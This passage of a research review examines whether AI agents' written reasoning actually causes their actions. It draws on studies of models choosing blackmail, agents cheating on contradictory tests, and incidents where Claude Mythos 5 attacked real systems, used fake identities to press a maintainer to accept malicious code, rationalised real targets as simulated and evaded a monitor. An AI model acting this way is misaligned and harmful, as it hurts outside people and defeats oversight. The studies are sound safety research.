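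To deal with this, Macar and colleagues measure a sentence's resilience. They resample from the sentence and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there, and they repeat this until the idea no longer comes back. The number of rounds that the idea survives is its resilience. They then measure importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns:

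$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a model otherwise equally likely to blackmail or not, that would be a change of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. By our calculation, chance alone would make two sets of 100 continuations drawn from identical probabilities differ by about 0.01 on average, so scores this small are indistinguishable from zero. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle about the affair, scored higher. The original measure, which allows the idea to return, gave all the categories similar scores.

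Macar and colleagues read the self-preservation sentences as rationalizations, because the models drop them easily and their absence barely affects the decision. Inserting such sentences into other traces also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. On this reading, the decision to blackmail comes from noticing the leverage and forming a plan to use it.

The way they labelled sentences strengthens the result. They labelled a plan that emphasized survival as self-preservation, not planning, which should have raised the self-preservation score if plans affect what the agent does.

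### What else could explain a small effect?

Deleting a sentence about survival leaves the reason to survive in place, because the emails about the shutdown stay in the prompt and the model reads them again in every continuation. This resembles the corridor with two keys, where removing one changes nothing because the other still opens the door. A model could also have a strong tendency to resist shutdown whether or not it writes about it, just as an agent might always pick up keys without explaining why. In either case, self-preservation could drive the blackmail while the sentences about it had no effect.

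Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and do not treat it as definitive evidence about whether the models act to preserve themselves. They still find it suggestive, because models often need to write out their goals and conclusions when a problem is too complex to solve without intermediate text.

The higher score for planning sentences should also be interpreted cautiously, because part of the difference comes from selecting continuations by what they leave out. A continuation that never mentions threatening Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever led the model away from the idea.

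A more direct way to test a motive is to change the situation that is supposed to produce it. *Model Incrimination* recommends reading the chain of thought for hypotheses about an agent's motives, then testing them this way. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents faced a test that contradicted the written specification. Some agents cheated to pass it and wrote justifications, for example that this was the only way to make all the tests pass. With one added sentence stating which requirement came first, no agent cheated in 280 episodes. In 279 of them, the agent left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict. The cheating therefore depended on the unclear instruction, which a reader of the justifications might have missed. Pressure to pass could still have contributed when the priority was unclear.

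### Sentences the model would and would not write

Researchers often test a model's reasoning by inserting a sentence into it. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling the model at the same point until it wrote a sentence with the intended meaning itself. The sentences expressed doubt, ethical concern or another option, and were meant to discourage blackmail, or whistleblowing in a similar scenario. Some of the inserted sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model or from a different run of the same model.

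The inserted sentences from outside had effects close to zero on how often the models chose blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and, for some targets, eliminated the behaviour. The researchers also classified what happened in the text immediately after each sentence, and ran the same comparison on mathematics problems:

| Task | Sentence | No effect | Acknowledged only | Plan changed |
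|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | Handwritten | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Resampled | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | Handwritten | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics | Resampled | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, a handwritten sentence changed the immediate plan almost as often as a resampled one, so the models often reacted to it but still made the same decision. In mathematics, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

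The handwritten and resampled sentences differ in more than who wrote them. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear anywhere. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", clearly referred to the idea just before it, that the woman Kyle was seeing might have his passcode and could interfere. Some of the difference in their effects may therefore come from how specific the sentences were. Either way, when an inserted sentence doesn't change a decision, that is weak evidence that the model's own doubts wouldn't change it.

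### A hint that no sentence mentions

Something can also influence a decision without appearing in the reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They found 40 questions where the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

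They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first sentence of the trace, and let the model finish it 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of wrong answers usually rose gradually as they kept more of the trace, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had the hint, which suggests that it reconsidered its reasoning less.

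Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The hint slightly affects which facts the model recalls and whether it goes back to check them, and these small effects accumulate, so there may be no decisive step. But even without a hint, keeping more of a trace usually makes its final answer more likely. Comparing the hinted traces with unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answers would show how much of the gradual rise is specific to hints.

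The same researchers found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in names suggesting ethnicity and gender. On average, differences in the kinds of sentences the model wrote accounted for 77.5% of the names' effect. That estimate comes from a regression, not from resampling.

### Decorative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, estimate how much of a typical trace has any effect on the answer. They slightly change the numbers in one step, make the model answer immediately, and measure how much its confidence in its original answer falls. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

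$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\,|\text{effect of } s \text{ with earlier steps intact}| + |\text{effect of } s \text{ with earlier steps altered}|\,\right)$$

The second measurement is for steps that have a backup. Suppose a model calculates a result and then checks it. Altering the check changes nothing while the original calculation is intact, so the first effect is zero. If the original calculation is wrong, a correct check might raise the model's confidence in the right answer from 0.2 to 0.7. The score would then be 0.25, and the check would count as a step the model can use.

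Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model released in 2026, were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were passages where the model appeared to check its own work. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, the model they tested kept most of its accuracy, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps.

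Like other tests that force an immediate answer, the score can miss a step whose effect comes later. In the binary-digits problem, the decision to convert to decimal would probably score close to zero, because its effect depends on calculations the model has not yet made. Calling a step "decorative" therefore means only that small changes to its numbers do not affect the answer at that point, not that the step was useless.

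### Agents that choose actions

In 2026, several research groups changed the reasoning of agents that issue commands or choose tools. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked two small Qwen models to archive files without moving any that were locked. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning written for the unlocked file, but never when given the reasoning written for the locked one. It moved the unlocked file in 45 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file after the swap in 41 of 104 pairs.

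The reasoning as a whole therefore had a strong effect on the action, even when it contradicted the history in the prompt. But when Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about the lock, the action changed in just one pair. The agents seem to have followed the plan in the text rather than the fact meant to justify it, which fits the importance of planning sentences in mathematics. However, swapping the reasoning had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B when a file's lock had changed during the task.

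*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines when an agent settles on an action. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, moves through a grid where it must collect a key to open a door. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. The researchers could identify where the text announced the choice in 753 decisions. In all but one of these, the preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. A sentence such as "I'll go left" therefore usually reports a choice that the agent would already have made if interrupted. Earlier sentences may still have shaped that choice, since the preferred move changed six times on average before it settled.

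Adding one sentence that recommended the agent's second choice still reversed the decision in every case where the agent's confidence in its eventual move was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. The recommendation's effect looks much larger than that of the handwritten sentences in the blackmail scenario, but Okcu and colleagues forced an immediate choice, whereas the blackmail models could keep reasoning after the insertion and return to their original plan.

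A choice may even be predictable before any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two models to predict whether they would use a tool. The classifiers were highly accurate before the models had written anything. Altering the activations to push the models towards or away from using a tool reversed 11% to 79% of decisions at the strongest setting. When one model was asked to play a song but had only a volume control, it normally explained that it couldn't. When pushed towards using a tool, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

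The model's explanation in that case obscures the real cause, the researchers' intervention. The experiment gives less clear evidence about what happens normally. The researchers kept altering the activations while the model wrote, so the results don't show that the model's state before it began writing was enough to determine the decision.

### Reasoning over a long run

There is much less evidence from long agent runs. The studies of agents described here mostly test single decisions or short tasks. Testing every sentence in one 144-sentence trace takes about 14,400 continuations. If an agent wrote that much before each of 100 actions, the same test would take about 1.44 million continuations, and many would have to run for dozens more steps.

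Observing long runs takes less work but cannot settle what caused an action. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Bouzenia and Pradel found that software agents' thoughts and actions didn't match in only 0.5% to 4.8% of steps, and that these mismatches were strongly associated with failure. We would expect such close agreement whether the thoughts caused the actions or merely described actions that had other causes.

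Some experiments delete whole blocks of reasoning instead of individual sentences. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports that an agent scored 0.87 on an office task with all its earlier reasoning and 0.67 with none. Keeping only the latest block restored the full score. In another test, deleting the reasoning after the agent had saved its code to disk did not change the score. The reasoning may well have shaped the code, but by then the file contained what the agent needed.

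Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, found a similar effect in a real coding session. An agent chose a solution but stated the decision only in its private reasoning. When the conversation became too long, the software replaced the history with a shorter version. The agent then abandoned its plan, built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

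The researchers restarted the session from just before that point. With the full history, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. They then compared three ways of shortening the history, with 35 runs each. One method preserved all the agent's visible messages and a list of its actions, and let it search its old reasoning. With this method, the agent kept to its plan about twice as often as with either alternative. It still did significantly better than with the alternatives when it couldn't search the reasoning.

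This result comes from a single session, although a second model also kept to the plan more often with the same method. It suggests that a decision can keep affecting a run without the sentence that stated it, because the agent's later messages and actions already reflect it. Deleting that sentence late in a run could therefore have little effect, even if writing it changed everything that followed.

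## Does an influential step reveal the agent's strategy?

People who read step scores often infer a strategy from them, such as "it looks for keys" or "it stops when it sees that it might hurt someone". This is a much stronger claim than saying that a step correlates with the outcome, which comparing recorded runs can support. It is also stronger than saying that the step caused the outcome, which researchers can test by changing the step and re-running the agent. A claim about strategy has to predict what the agent will do in other situations, so re-running the same task can't establish it.

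### An accident can decide a run

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One of them, an internal research model, spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It attacked, but stopped as soon as it realised its mistake.

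When Anthropic resampled the run, the model continued attacking on most other trajectories, so the good ending in that transcript may have been luck. Someone who read only the transcript would probably pick the realisation as the decisive step and infer that the model backs off once it knows its targets are real.

Chance could have affected whether the model recognised that its target was real, or whether it stopped once it knew. If the model stops in 20% of continuations, it might recognise the truth 20% of the time and always stop when it does, or it might always recognise the truth and stop 20% of the time. In the first case it has a reliable rule about real targets but is bad at spotting them, while in the second it has no such rule. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to count how often the model stops in only those continuations where it realises that its target is real.

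Advantage gives high scores to accidents like this. Suppose a step has two options. The agent chooses the first with probability $p$, and its expected outcome is higher than the other's by $g$. The value before the choice is $pQ_1 + (1-p)Q_2$, so the advantage of the first option is

$$A = Q_1 - \left[pQ_1 + (1-p)Q_2\right] = (1-p)\,g$$

The gap $g$ measures how much was at stake, and $1-p$ measures how unusual the choice was. If stopping completely decides the outcome, it has an advantage of 0.90 for a model that stops 10% of the time and 0.01 for a model that stops 99% of the time. The choices that reveal an agent's strategy are those where a lot was at stake and the agent nearly always chose the same way, but ranking steps by advantage puts them near the bottom.

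### Different policies behind the same record

The three agents that picked up the key for different reasons had the same value at every step. Resampling their runs thousands of times therefore wouldn't tell them apart, but changing the corridor would.

Anthropic's incidents are a less tidy example of this. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 both attacked real systems. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation. The researchers made it clearer that it wasn't, but this had little effect until the evidence was unambiguous. They made different edits for each model, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, an engineer who saw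 only "attacked an outside system" in both logs would have no reason to expect the two models to respond to different remedies.

### Habits, detours and small effects

A choice the agent always makes has an advantage of zero, so its habits disappear from a ranking of steps. Researchers can study these habits by forcing a different action and watching what the agent does next, as well as how the run ends. Suppose the key-and-door corridor has no step limit and researchers make the agent walk past the key. This can distinguish between two agents that had identical scores before the intervention. An agent that wants the key for the door will turn back, while one that grabs whatever lies in its path will walk on.

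Forcing a step can put the agent in a situation it would never reach by itself, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to what it normally does. This is a practical problem for language models. In the blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues, sentences inserted from outside had much less effect on the final decision than sentences the model had written itself.

An agent that works around obstacles makes every step look dispensable. Say the agent can open the door with a key, force it with a crowbar, or ring the caretaker. Each works nine times in ten, independently of the others, and the agent tries them in turn until the door opens:

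| Routes blocked | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.999 |
| Any one | 0.990 |
| Any two | 0.900 |
| All three | 0 |

Blocking one route lowers the success rate by less than one percentage point, which a few hundred replays would not detect. Blocking all three shows how much the agent depends on having some way through. Blocking a single route is still informative if researchers look at the agent's behaviour instead of its success rate. An agent that switches to the crowbar when the key is missing, and to the caretaker when both are, is evidently trying to get the door open. This flexibility hides each step's influence on the success rate, but it is also some of the best evidence that the agent has a goal. Researchers have to know all the routes, though. If they overlook the caretaker, they will conclude that neither the key nor the crowbar matters much.

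A strategy can also have a small effect at each of many steps, like the hint that gradually shifted a model's reasoning towards a wrong answer. Suppose a habit of double-checking adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of success at each of 100 steps, raising the overall chance from 30% to 70%. With 100 continuations that keep a step and 100 that resample it, the difference in success rates has a standard error of about 7 points. Reducing that error to 0.2 points would take about 125,000 continuations of each kind per step. The overall 40-point difference would be easy to detect by comparing 100 complete runs with the habit against 100 without it.

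Comparing transcripts from many runs lets researchers count how often agents refuse, give up or repeat themselves, and check whether the pattern holds across tasks and models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results from an early case study of transcript analysis in October 2025 on its blog, *Updates on AISI's work*.

But counting across runs supports only the weakest of the three claims. If agents double-check more on easy tasks, double-checking will correlate with success even if it doesn't help. Researchers can control for this by turning the habit on for some whole runs of a task and off for others, for instance with an instruction, and comparing the results.

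### Can people predict the agent?

Someone who understands an agent's strategy should be able to predict its choices in new situations. Most studies of highlighted moments test something easier. With the HIGHLIGHTS summaries, people picked the better of two Ms. Pac-Man players, which they could do without being able to predict either one's next move.

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) examines how people reconstruct an agent's policy from a few examples of its behaviour. People generalised differently in different settings. They might assume that the agent would do what it did in similar situations, or work out what it was trying to achieve and reason from that. They could reconstruct the policy better when the researchers chose examples to suit the way they were generalising. A method that ranks moments by their effect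 on the outcome doesn't take this into account, so it may select dramatic escapes when the viewer needs to see an ordinary turn to understand the strategy.

Showing people important moments does help them understand an agent, though. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues showed people summaries of Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. People who saw important states understood the agents significantly better than people who saw randomly chosen states. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases.

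Any such test needs a baseline. If an agent turns left 90% of the time, a person who always predicts "left" will be right 90% of the time despite having learned almost nothing. The best test situations are those where two plausible strategies lead to different choices, as with the brass button and the moved key in the corridor.

### A plan that researchers could rewrite

Researchers can also look for the strategy inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. The agent is a recurrent network that learned from rewards alone, without being given a planning procedure or a model of the game.

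The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if at all. Another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Together, the predictions map the moves the agent has yet to make.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the activations. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions for the long route to the agent's activations. This could steer the agent onto the long route, although the board was unchanged. The agent also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving, and this ability emerged during training at about the same time as the plans.

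This is stronger evidence than a step score, partly because it covers moves that would score zero. If the agent always carries out its plan, resampling any single move gives the same move, but changing the plan changes the whole route. The probes also work on levels outside their training data, which supports a claim about the policy, not just one run.

Sokoban makes plans unusually easy to study. The researchers could guess in advance that a plan would consist of directions on squares, and they could check each prediction against the moves that followed. When a language-model agent negotiates a contract or repairs a program, there is no such grid to suggest what form its plan would take. In the incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's analysis of activations only "weakly" suggested that the model's statements might not match its internal state.

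### What changing the facts showed about Mythos 5

For most language-model agents, the practical test of a strategy is still to change the situation. AISI and Anthropic both did this for the same run in 2026.

In July, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, which had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Its *Incident Report*, from August, describes 10 runs in which an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

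In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". The transcript fits two explanations. Mythos 5 may have mistaken these people for part of the exercise, and would have stopped if it had known they weren't. Or it may have been pursuing the task by any route left open, and would have continued anyway.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested these predictions for AISI. In long runs, the software periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another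 model simulated the results of its actions. In separate copies, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued or prepared the attack in all 25 samples with 16 clarifications. With so few samples, the true rate could be as low as about 86%, but there was no sign of the large fall that the mistaken-belief explanation predicts.

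When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 samples, so the explanation that it attacks whatever happens is also wrong. Both results fit a narrower pattern, in which the model carried on despite facts that made the attack wrong but usually obeyed an explicit prohibition. Järviniemi and colleagues are still concerned about the three failures, though they point out that such limits would normally come from the user or the developer, not a summary.

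The edited summaries may have made the test harder to interpret. They contained both a plan to attack and statements that undermined it, and Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned about the contradiction. A model that resolves a contradiction in favour of its existing plan behaves badly, but differently from one that accepts the facts and ignores them. The direct questions help because they show that the model could reach the right answer from the same summary. Five other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear for just three models, including Mythos 5.

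### Excuses that all point one way

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how Mythos 5 justified treating the maintainer as simulated. They listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid, all favouring that conclusion. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such a file. Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications more often than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

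The researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model reads the evidence in favor of the conclusion that would let it finish its task. A sincere expectation could also produce one-sided errors. Someone who has entered an exercise expects the people in it to be actors, and will explain away signs that they aren't. To separate the two explanations, researchers could design a task that the agent can complete only if the target is real. A motivated reasoner should then start mistaking fake targets for real ones, while an agent with a fixed expectation should not.

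Anthropic's September assessment of a different attack by Mythos 5 offers some further evidence. Separate copies of the model saw each tool result from that attack without the preceding context. They were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the run, so something in the context was shaping its interpretation. But the context included both the task, which was a motive to misread the results, and the instruction that there was no internet access, which was an honest reason to be mistaken.

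Other behavior in the same incident is harder to explain as an honest mistake. Several times, Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the real internet and noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. If the model would take the step either way, its belief that the environment was simulated doesn't explain the step.

Anthropic itself had drawn the wrong conclusion from such statements. In July it reported that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". One of its automated monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident through a similar mistake, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment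 as simulated.

A judge looking for the decisive step may not find such a statement. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which AISI's models continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

### Before and after the attack began

AISI's clarifications came when Mythos 5 was already about to submit the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the same run with replays from other points. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the results:

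| Where the replay started | What the researchers edited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% |
| Early in the run | The model's reasoning, to note possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| During the attack | Nothing | Stopped in 2% |
| During the attack | The transcript, to show that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

According to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026), the edits during the attack also indicated that the approach was wrong. The late replays are consistent with AISI's result that facts about the target made almost no difference once the plan was under way. The early replays show that the attack wasn't inevitable. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum".

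The early and late edits differ in content as well as timing. The early edit added a concern about harm to the model's own reasoning, while the late edit changed the evidence it saw. A model may act on a concern that appears to be its own but disregard evidence when it has to draw the conclusion itself. Changing the evidence early and the reasoning late would show how much of the difference in their effects is due to timing.

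Step scores would have shown little of this. If 83% of runs from an early point lead to an attack, no single choice there can raise the probability of an attack by more than 0.17. During the attack, when 98% of replays continue it, the limit is 0.02. Yet an investigator most needs to know the 98% figure, because it means the model is very unlikely to correct itself.

### The same behaviour in new scenarios

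If Mythos 5 has a strategy of pursuing a task past its permitted limits, it should also do so in situations that differ from the original run. The 122 original runs are limited evidence of such a strategy. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, but these runs were not independent. One agent used GitHub, a code-sharing site, to leave instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which may have pushed agents towards forbidden ones. AISI doesn't consider this a full explanation, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed.

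Järviniemi and colleagues therefore built 100 new simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a cybersecurity task with a specified target and a summary of earlier attempts that had failed. They measured how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and looked at the reasons in its reasoning when it didn't:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
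|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

In scenarios with different details, Mythos 5 repeated what it had done in the original run, so the incident was not just a fluke. All 100 scenarios were cybersecurity tasks in which permitted methods had already failed, so the claim must be limited to such tasks.

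The last two rows show how two different policies can produce the same score. Neither model attempted delivery, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. If those were their real reasons, removing the obstacles would make GPT-5.5 more dangerous but would not change Opus 5.5. Researchers could test this by making the attack easier.

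Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 in both Anthropic's and AISI's tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that the two organisations explain the improvement differently. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs in the new scenarios, and the newer Claude models did so far more often. A model that always behaves well will act identically to one that behaves well only when it suspects a test, in every scenario they both recognise as a test. More scenarios of the same kind can't distinguish them, so AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic.
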